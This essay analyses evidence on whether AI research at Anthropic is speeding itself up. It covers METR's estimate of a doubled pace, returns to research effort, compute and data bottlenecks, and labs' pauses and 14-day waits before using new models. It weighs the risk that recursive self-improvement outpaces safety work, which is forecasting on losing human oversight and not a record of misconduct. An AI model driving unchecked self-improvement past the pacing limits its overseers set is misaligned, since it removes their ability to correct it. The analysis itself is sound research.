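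The most dramatic numbers in the report come from informal Slack polls. Employees with access to the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. A twelvefold individual gain would make the organisation between 1.6 and 3.9 times as fast, depending on which conversion in the table above is right. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate of 2, but also with almost any other value in its range.

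Readers can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's report, which runs to about 100 pages. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

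METR was free to publish its conclusions, including some unwelcome to Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

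### How well the estimate holds up

The assessment covers only Anthropic. When analysts include models from other developers, the estimated acceleration falls to about 1.4 times. Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI for research, or it may have been catching up in ways unrelated to its use of AI. Comparable data from inside OpenAI or Google would help separate these explanations, because other companies that use AI heavily in research should show a similar acceleration if AI is the main cause.

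AECI's focus on well-specified tasks could make the acceleration look too large. METR also sees a risk that it looks too small, because growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

METR considers it possible that the baseline period was unusually slow, which would inflate the result. For example, if Anthropic's normal pace was 15 points a year but it managed only 12 in the baseline period, a pace of 22.8 points a year would be 1.9 times the baseline but only 1.5 times normal.

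The estimates of acceleration also rest on few models. When Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found that growth was 1.86 times as fast after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 as before it, or 4.28 times as fast if the new trend started at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored about what the old trend predicted. Mowshowitz concedes that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate had not changed. A jump of 8 points followed by a year of growth at the old rate of 15 would give 23 points for the year. That would look like an acceleration of about 1.5 times, but it might never be repeated. The main reason to doubt this interpretation is the newer internal models, of which there are only a few.

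New training methods could produce such a change without much help from AI. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration of 2024 largely to reasoning models, which brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Most of METR's baseline period comes after that shift, so reasoning models can't easily explain the later acceleration, but another advance of the same kind could. METR acknowledges that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The 80 per cent figure is an informed judgement, not a measurement, but it deserves some weight because METR's access to staff and internal data put it in a better position than any outsider to look for such causes.

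### More automation without faster progress?

Naam argued in September 2026 that automation of AI research had increased without a matching increase in the rate of progress. He reasoned that if AI advances were speeding up further AI research, progress should have kept accelerating as AI did more of the work.

The public evidence at the time fitted his argument well. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code had risen from the low single digits to more than 80 per cent in about 15 months. Over the same period, the best score on the public Epoch index kept rising at a fairly steady rate of about 14 points a year, and GPT-6 Astra scored close to the trend. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that AI had taken over a lot of coding work that had never been the bottleneck in AI research.

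METR's assessment undercuts part of that argument, because progress at Anthropic does seem to have sped up, and the clearest evidence came from models that Naam could not have seen. Public scores also lag behind research, because a company must train, test and release a model before anyone outside can score it. A steady public trend in September was therefore weak evidence about what was happening inside the laboratories that month.

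But the timing suggests that automation alone didn't cause the acceleration. METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, and four months later Claude still led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research. If AI contributed much to the early acceleration, it did so as an assistant. Claude's share rose from 1 to 26 per cent afterwards, but METR made only a single comparison of before and after October 2025, so we can't tell from it how much that rise added.

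A narrower version of Naam's argument still holds. Good assistants could double the pace of research just once, which would give a steeper straight line on the index. In a strengthening loop, the pace would keep rising as the models improve, to three times the old rate and then four. METR lists signs that some growth rates have risen further recently among the reasons its estimate might be too low. The public version of the report doesn't contain enough evidence for outsiders to tell whether those signs are the start of a second acceleration or noise in the first.

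## Whether diminishing returns stop the acceleration

Even a machine that outdoes every human researcher might not keep speeding up AI progress. People make the easy discoveries first, so the ones that remain are harder. If each round of progress raises the difficulty of the next round more than it raises research ability, self-improvement slows down.

### Research gets harder

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The fish in shallow water bite readily and are caught first, and the rest are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields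 fell by 15 per cent.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied this pattern in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). One of their main examples is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad reports that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the pace only by putting far more labour and capital into research.

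Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so productivity fell by only about 13 per cent per doubling. Thorstad warns that even a small decline like this becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. He accepts that AI researchers would have one advantage over human ones, since machines are good at mastering the growing body of existing knowledge. But the shortage of ideas left to find is a property of the field, so AI researchers would face it too.

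The same figures show why diminishing returns don't necessarily stop a loop. Research effort doubled just over four times while transistor counts doubled 21 times, or about five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, and each doubling of transistors had doubled their number, the supply of researchers would have grown much faster than the need for them. The falling productivity of research would not by itself have stopped the loop, though the chips would still have needed factories.

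Diminishing returns can also limit how intelligent a self-improving AI becomes, but only if they diminish fast enough. Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* gives the example of an AI whose every improvement is half the size of the one before, so that it never gets past twice its original intelligence. If the improvements shrank more slowly, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, its intelligence would eventually pass any limit.

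### Exponential inputs and linear results

Thorstad also argues that faster computers have added surprisingly little intelligence. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. If exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in intelligence, exponential growth in intelligence would need hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

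The computer scientist Edward Felten had made a similar argument in a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, although both computing power and chess algorithms had improved exponentially. Felten reasoned that if designing machines were like playing chess, the speed of improvement would be proportional to the logarithm of the machine's intelligence. A machine whose intelligence rose from a thousand units to a million would improve only twice as fast as before, and growth would be barely more than linear.

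Felten finds it very plausible that machine design works this way, but concedes that nobody knows. Chess ratings can't settle the question, partly because Elo is a logarithmic scale. More importantly, a chess program doesn't design the next chess program, so its rating doesn't measure how much a better designer speeds up design.

Today's AI shows a version of Thorstad's pattern. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by a roughly constant amount each time its training compute doubles. Their figures imply about 4.5 points per doubling. But if each extra point multiplied research output by the same factor, exponential growth in compute would still produce exponential growth in research output, even though the score rose only linearly.

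Chalmers argued that gains in design ability don't shrink from one generation to the next. He thought a 10 per cent gain would probably lead to a larger one in the next generation, and he pointed to how much more Alan Turing could design than an average person. Thorstad replies that a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that returns stay high over many rounds.

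### Whether AI labour can keep up

A stronger reply accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that AI could increase the number of researchers much faster. Chan and colleagues note that the United States took seven decades to increase its number of human researchers a hundredfold. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would then grow another hundredfold within months or years. This growth would take about four years if efficiency tripled annually and two if it rose tenfold annually.

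Chan and colleagues list diminishing returns among the frictions that could prevent an explosion. Whether labour grows fast enough to overcome them depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

### Estimating r

Researchers estimate r from two growth rates. In the research equation, steady growth in efficiency requires research inputs to grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. While growth is steady:

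r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Both are continuous growth rates, so a quantity that triples every year has a rate of ln(3), or about 1.10. If efficiency and inputs both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency triples while inputs only double, r is about 1.6. The same calculation gives an r of about 5 for Moore's law.

Much of the recent debate relies on estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Chan and colleagues report that the central values of these estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli compares two of them with his own estimate and others, including one for chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues and one for computer vision by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden.

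| Field | Estimate by | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most central values are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. Felten's example, chess, has the lowest estimate, and language models have the highest. A self-improving chess program might therefore have slowed down even if self-improving language models would not. But poor data could also explain the difference between the fields.

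Data on research inputs are especially poor. In principle, input growth is the average growth of three inputs, weighted by what companies spend on each. These are human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to run AI researchers. Headcounts are easier to find, but they include employees who do no research.

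The choice of input can move r across the threshold. Suppose that each year efficiency triples, a company's research staff doubles, and its computing power grows 3.3-fold, about as fast as the world's stock of AI chips. Counting only staff gives an r of 1.58, counting only computing power gives 0.92, and counting both gives about 1.07 if staff make up a third of spending and computing power the rest. Leaving out a fast-growing input makes r look too high, because the analyst credits the remaining inputs with progress that they didn't produce alone.

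Efficiency is also hard to measure. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold growth a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others the whole process. If inputs triple every year, those estimates imply an r between 0.37 and 2.1.

### A tenfold pace within 18 months

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research if r stayed at the levels that Ho and Whitfill found. With no other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 1.5 years, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

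This projection requires r to stay constant while algorithms improve enormously. The table assumes that efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, and that β, which describes how fast ideas get harder to find, stays at 1.01. Chan and colleagues' central case has an r of about 1.39, and their slower initial growth rate adds about two months to the time in the table.

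| r | Doublings of efficiency before the pace is tenfold | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1.89 | 3.7 | 6.5 months |
| 1.39 | 8.5 | 15 months |
| 1.26 | 12.7 | 22 months |
| 1.05 | 66 | 9.6 years |

The cost of matching GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is about 9.5 doublings of cost-efficiency. The projection's central case therefore assumes that returns hold up through almost as many doublings.

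Thorstad's point about compounding matters more when r is close to 1. For the pace to rise tenfold with an r of 1.05, returns would have to stay at that level for 66 doublings of efficiency, and nobody has evidence about progress over a range close to that. With an r of 1.89, the same rise would take fewer than four doublings, so it could happen long before returns declined. If r was 0.73, the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision, the pace would fall by about 17 per cent with every doubling.

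Some improvements have a known ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. A kernel that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double its efficiency. AI might improve such code very quickly, producing what they call a growth spurt. The spurt would end once those gains ran out, unless AI also improved the parts that still had room for improvement. A high r measured during a spurt would therefore be weak evidence of what came next.

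### What one more index point is worth

These projections begin after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration while people still do much of the work. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- the return to research, which is r
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point
- the rise in ECI points when efficiency grows by one natural-log unit, or about 2.7-fold

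Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three quantities is above 1. They estimate the first at 1, because efficiency and inputs have both been roughly tripling every year, and the third at 6.5. The second therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If each point raises research effort by about 15 per cent, 4.5 points nearly double it. When r is 1, doubling research effort doubles efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this test Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

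Their rough estimate of the actual value is 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI multiplied their output by about four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4.

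The estimate probably overstates the average, since it relies on people's judgement of their own productivity and treats a gain in researchers' productivity as an equal gain in the speed of all research. Under the conversion formula Kwa uses, a fourfold gain for each researcher makes the whole organisation only about 2.1 times as fast. That is about 5 per cent per point, a third of what the threshold requires.

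But an average over 16 points can hide a steep recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is probably increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight points raised output by only 20 per cent in total, and the next eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, each later point would have been worth about 15 per cent, roughly the threshold, even though the average was still 9 per cent.

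The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on r. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for computer vision, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 12. With their estimate for language models, the threshold falls to about 8, and the estimate of 9 per cent would be just above it. The conclusion that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on a value of r that the data can't determine precisely.

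### What METR's findings would change

Cunningham and colleagues published their calculation in September 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so any update to it is an inference. The staff polls offer one way to update the 9 per cent figure. The Indian Express reports that self-reported productivity gains doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's most capable internal model. If that model was 4.5 ECI points better than Mythos 5, a doubling would work out to about 15 per cent a point. If it was nine points better, which is about four months of progress at twice the public index's usual pace, a doubling would work out to about 8 per cent a point. The polls are weak evidence, and they could put the value on either side of the threshold, depending on the gap between the two models.

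METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is better evidence, but it is relevant to r as well as to the value of a point. If models improve twice as fast with no faster growth in training compute, algorithmic efficiency is probably growing much faster than threefold a year. Research inputs may have jumped too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If growth in efficiency and growth in inputs had sped up in the same proportion, r would not have changed. The simple ratio is also less reliable during an acceleration, because it assumes steady growth.

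According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Infobae reports that METR's understanding of possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Even so, METR's finding is evidence against a forecast that returns are about to collapse. It doesn't contradict Thorstad, who accepts that returns can be high for a while but doubts that they stay high over many rounds of self-improvement.

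Together, METR's findings make a value near 15 per cent seem more plausible than it did in September. They don't show that Anthropic has reached it, because a loop below the threshold can also speed up research for a time as AI takes on more of the work.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the simple research equation, many weak researchers can substitute for one strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model, published in October 2026, separates two kinds of progress, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

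How much AI can speed up research depends on how many of the tasks it can do and how many chips are available to run it, and neither can make up for a lack of the other. If AI could do half of all research tasks and cost nothing to run, people would still have to do the other half. In Tadepalli's baseline model, this limits total research to about six times what the human staff could produce alone. If AI could do every task, but the available chips supplied only as much labour as the human staff, total research could at most double, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks.

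Tadepalli's model therefore has two returns instead of a single r, and both must exceed 1 for a software intelligence explosion. He defines this explosion as acceleration that sustains itself while computing power and human labour stay fixed, though in his model the same conditions also produce a finite-time singularity.

He calculates the return for efficiency by dividing its growth rate, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, which gives 1.07. For capability, he has to estimate how quickly the human share of the work is shrinking, which nobody measures directly. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its METR time horizon and none that is longer. He then calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in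 time horizons to better software, and also allows for how easily one research task can substitute for another. His estimate of the return for capability is 3.45.

Efficiency is therefore more likely than capability to stop the loop, and it only just meets its condition. Doubling cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and sustaining the loop requires a factor of 2. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the inputs. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, and only the capability condition held in another 37 per cent. He doesn't interpret 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence.

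The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than knowing all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85 per cent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Tadepalli considers the growth estimate based on falling prices for running open models the most relevant. Used alone, it would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to 1.36, but it covers few models and a short period, so he combines it with three slower estimates from training.

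His result has the same weakness as other estimates of r, because he divides by growth in staff alone and leaves out computing power for experiments. If computing power counted as an input and grew faster than staff, the efficiency return could easily fall below 1. His capability estimate assumes that METR's tasks resemble AI research, although they are tidier than most real work. The model also never reaches full automation, so it can't describe an AI workforce that no longer has to wait for people to do any of the tasks. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

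## Limits from computing power, data, time and human choice

If r is above 1, extra research effort yields more than proportional gains, but the effort has to keep growing for progress to keep accelerating. Research needs chips, data and time as well as researchers. If one of these is necessary and its supply stays fixed, each additional AI researcher achieves less than the one before. Self-improvement can then speed up for a while and stall, even if ideas get harder to find no faster than the estimate of r assumed.

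### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A restaurant can replace some of its kitchen staff with a dishwashing machine, but extra cooks are of little use without more stoves. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

Suppose a company's AI research labour grows a hundredfold while its computing power for experiments stays the same. A standard formula gives the total research effort:

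effort = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

*L* is labour and *E* is experimental computing power. Both start at 1 and initially matter equally. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *E*.

| σ | Relationship | Effort after labour grows 100-fold | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect complements | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Strong complements | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | Weak complements | 5.3 | 16 |
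| 1 | Borderline | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | Substitutes | 30 | no limit |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips, is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers don't quite double the research effort, and a million times as many would add almost nothing more. If σ is 0.8, the ceiling is eight times as high. So we need to know how strongly labour and chips complement each other, because a loop with weak complements could go a long way before the shortage of chips mattered.

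This also changes the value of r needed for progress to accelerate. With chips fixed and AI labour proportional to algorithmic efficiency, progress accelerates only while a 1 per cent rise in labour raises research effort by more than 1/r per cent. If r is 1.39, that threshold is about 0.72 per cent. In the borderline row of the table, a 1 per cent rise in labour always raises research effort by about 0.5 per cent, so r would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate.

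If σ is 0.5 but researchers are scarce enough at first that 1 per cent more labour adds 0.9 per cent to effort, the loop accelerates with r at 1.39. By the time labour has grown about 3.5-fold, another 1 per cent adds only 0.72 per cent, because the supply of chips has not grown. The growth rate falls from then on, although r is still 1.39.

Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could run short in this way: human labour, data, and computing power for each of three uses (experiments, running AI researchers and training). They also model how better AI could ease these shortages by earning money to buy more chips and data. In the example with σ at 0.5, tripling the chips along with the hundredfold rise in labour would raise research effort to 5.8 times its starting level instead of 1.98 times. But the growth in chips and data comes from outside the software loop, and they warn that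 shortages of electricity or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, may eventually limit it.

### Whether experiments keep needing more chips

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from leading AI companies' past use of staff and computing power. Labour and computing power looked like substitutes in one of their two specifications and complements in the other.

The difference comes from how they measured computing power. One specification uses the total amount available for research. As chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, companies shifted heavily towards chips, as you would expect if chips could do some of the researchers' work. The other uses the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that a company could afford. These experiments became more expensive as frontier models grew, but companies didn't replace them with staff, which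 suggests that they needed both experiments and researchers.

Suppose a company has 1,000 units of computing power for research, and training its largest model takes 100 units. It can run ten full-size experiments. If both numbers grow fiftyfold, it can still run only ten. Past data can't show whether total computing power or the number of full-size experiments matters, because that depends on what researchers can learn from smaller experiments.

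Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier training runs grow. It is unclear whether experiments do need this. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and more research might improve those extrapolations. If a company could test a method at a hundredth of full size, it could run a thousand experiments instead of the ten in the example.

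In a software-only explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so the largest training run can't keep growing for long, and neither can the computing power needed for a full-size experiment. The number of full-size experiments therefore no longer has to fall, but a workforce a hundred times larger still couldn't run more of them. AI researchers might learn more from each experiment by choosing experiments better. How much more would depend on their research judgement, and AI systems have a mixed record on that.

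### Internet text and self-generated practice

Developers have relied heavily on internet text and demonstrations by human experts to train AI systems. According to Chan and colleagues, internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Experts may also struggle to show a superhuman system how to do something better than it already can.

In code and mathematics, developers have partly got around both limits. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones work, and the model learns from the results, so nobody has to write out the solution first. Developers can therefore make up for part of the data shortage with more computing power, but they still need to find suitable problems.

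The checking can work even where no human expert could have supplied an example. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It was originally 17.4 million lines long, which a person would struggle to read, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

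AI agents can produce some of the data they need for AI research by testing their own changes to a training method. In biology, the data might come from an experiment that takes months and gives a noisy result. A lack of data could therefore limit AI self-improvement less than it limits other fields, which is one way that AI research could accelerate without medicine doing the same.

Researchers also disagree about how much new data the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues cite several papers that expect a shortage of good data to hold AI back. They also cite Anson Ho and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that an algorithm that learns twice as much from each page has the same effect as twice as many pages. On that view, data would not become a bottleneck as long as such improvements continued.

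### Tasks that resist automation

The table of complements applies to tasks as well as chips. If people must still do, at the same speed, work that used to take 10 per cent of research time, Amdahl's law implies that research as a whole can become at most ten times as fast.

That ceiling can rise. If the human part shrinks from 10 per cent to 5, the ceiling rises from tenfold to twentyfold. If the human part halves every six months, the ceiling doubles every six months. So progress might keep accelerating even if human work always limits it, as long as AI takes over the remaining work quickly enough.

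In 2026, Chan and colleagues, including Tom Davidson, reported that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle trigger an intelligence explosion despite such bottlenecks. Their model depends on hardware as well as software, and the factories needed for better hardware usually take years to build. It therefore gives only indirect support for an explosion driven by software alone.

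Nobody has data on which tasks will be hardest to automate, or how much they will hold back the rest. The little evidence that exists is mixed. AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

The missing evidence matters for forecasts that extrapolate the automated share. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Companies probably automate the easiest tasks first. If so, the rise from 1 to 26 per cent is weak evidence about the last few per cent, which would set the pace.

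### Training runs of three months

Training runs can take three months or more, so Chan and colleagues consider them the most important process that takes a long time however many people work on it. A hundred times as many researchers can prepare a better run, but they can't use the resulting model until training finishes. Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when the time between AI generations can no longer shrink.

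One proposed way around this is to keep improving the same model after its main training, instead of training a new one each time. This could shorten each round of improvement to weeks, but it is unclear how much a single base model can be improved this way.

Another way to shorten each round is to make training more efficient. If a run became three times as efficient, a company could reach the same capability in one month instead of three. It could also train for the full three months and get a better model, which is how companies have used most of their efficiency gains in the past. A company that wanted the fastest possible loop would have to weigh shorter rounds against larger improvements in each round. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

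Frequent new models are not necessarily frequent rounds of self-improvement, which makes it hard for outsiders to estimate generation time. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October, or roughly one every month or two. If each run took three months, the runs must have overlapped, and each model would have finished too late to have much influence on the basic design of the next.

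### METR's search for bottlenecks

METR's investigators looked for several of these limits inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, they saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly obstruct further progress in the next 12 months. They were not confident in this, because new information had changed their view several times.

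This is evidence against the strictest version of the claim that computing power limits research, at least for now. If the number of experiments was already the limit and was barely rising, AI assistance should not have helped to double the pace. But Anthropic's supply of chips has grown along with its labour, whereas the example with a hundredfold rise in labour holds chips fixed, so the faster pace doesn't show what would happen if only labour grew.

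METR's finding also covers only the twelve months after the report's publication, which end in November 2027. A bottleneck that starts to limit progress in 2028, as the shortage of internet text might, would be consistent with that finding. The report's list of four limits also omits hard-to-automate tasks and the length of training runs.

Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Full publication might therefore have shown readers why METR was unsure, but not resolved the uncertainty. It would probably help most with experiment compute, where data on how a company divides its chips could narrow the range for σ.

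### Pauses and pacing

Extrapolating a trend assumes that people will keep making the choices they made while the data accumulated, including how fast to go. In 2026 some of those choices changed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training in August and a hold on its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* that the company paused further training of its most capable models in late September. Days later, Reuters (2026) relayed a report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had released that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November.

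In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up, though he added that progress would "still seem fast". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

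On 30 November Amodei announced more specific measures. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. He still opposes a complete halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

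No published measure yet shows a slowdown. GPT-6 Astra came out after OpenAI's August pause and scored close to the trend on Epoch AI's index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend in November. METR still found a doubled pace in an assessment that overlapped with Amodei's first call to slow down. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

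But these measures could easily miss a pause. Two weeks is about 4 per cent of a year, while METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace. Six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 points to Epoch's index at its usual rate, or 3.2 at twice that rate, and the uncertainty interval for a single model can be more than six points wide. Any effect would also show up late, because if pretraining starts in January and takes three months, the delayed model can't be scored before April 2027.

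A pause in releases can distort the public series in the other direction. Anthropic has also recently paused general releases of new frontier models. If it keeps training them, a chart of public models might flatten even as the company's internal progress continues. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI published the history of its pretraining perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and asked other companies to do the same. Companies can report perplexity without releasing a model, but it would miss gains from later stages of training.

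Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a delay took place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. It accepts that the schedule probably changed, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

The effect of the 14-day wait depends on how much better each new model is, because the company can keep using the old one. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one makes it 2.4 times as fast. After two weeks with the old model, the company is about 2.3 days behind where it would be with the new one. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the company would be about 11 days behind. The delay is short when progress is steady and longer when a model brings a sudden jump,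 but it never exceeds 14 days per model.

In theory, even this 14-day wait would rule out a finite-time singularity if every company observed it in every round, because it sets a minimum time per generation. It would still allow up to 26 rounds a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Claude would need six more generations to reach a critical level once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about a year to a year and a half. Whether the longer waits happen depends on legislators and rival companies.

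## What a fitted curve can say about the future

Even if no shortage of chips or data gets in the way and no company slows down, a forecaster who extends the trend still has to choose which curve to extend, and past data help little with that choice. Curves that stay close together for years can later diverge, with one levelling off while another grows toward infinity.

### Three curves that nearly agree

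Forecasters mostly choose among three curves, each of which follows from a rule for how fast a quantity *A* grows:

- exponential: dA/dt = kA
- logistic: dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/K)
- hyperbolic: dA/dt = kA^(1+ε)

Logistic growth is S-shaped because it slows as *A* approaches a ceiling, *K*. Ord notes that its equation is the exponential one minus a term that starts very small and only later dominates. When *A* is 1 per cent of *K*, it grows 1 per cent more slowly than an exponential would. The hyperbolic rule is the research equation with AI supplying the labour.

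Here is one example of each, starting from 1, with *t* in years:

- exponential: A = 2^t
- logistic: A = 500 / (1 + 499 × 2^(−t))
- hyperbolic: A = (1 − t/12)^(−6.84)

The logistic curve has a ceiling of 500. The hyperbolic curve becomes infinite in year 12, and each doubling takes about 10 per cent less time than the one before.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
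| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 16 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 57 | 64 | 115 |
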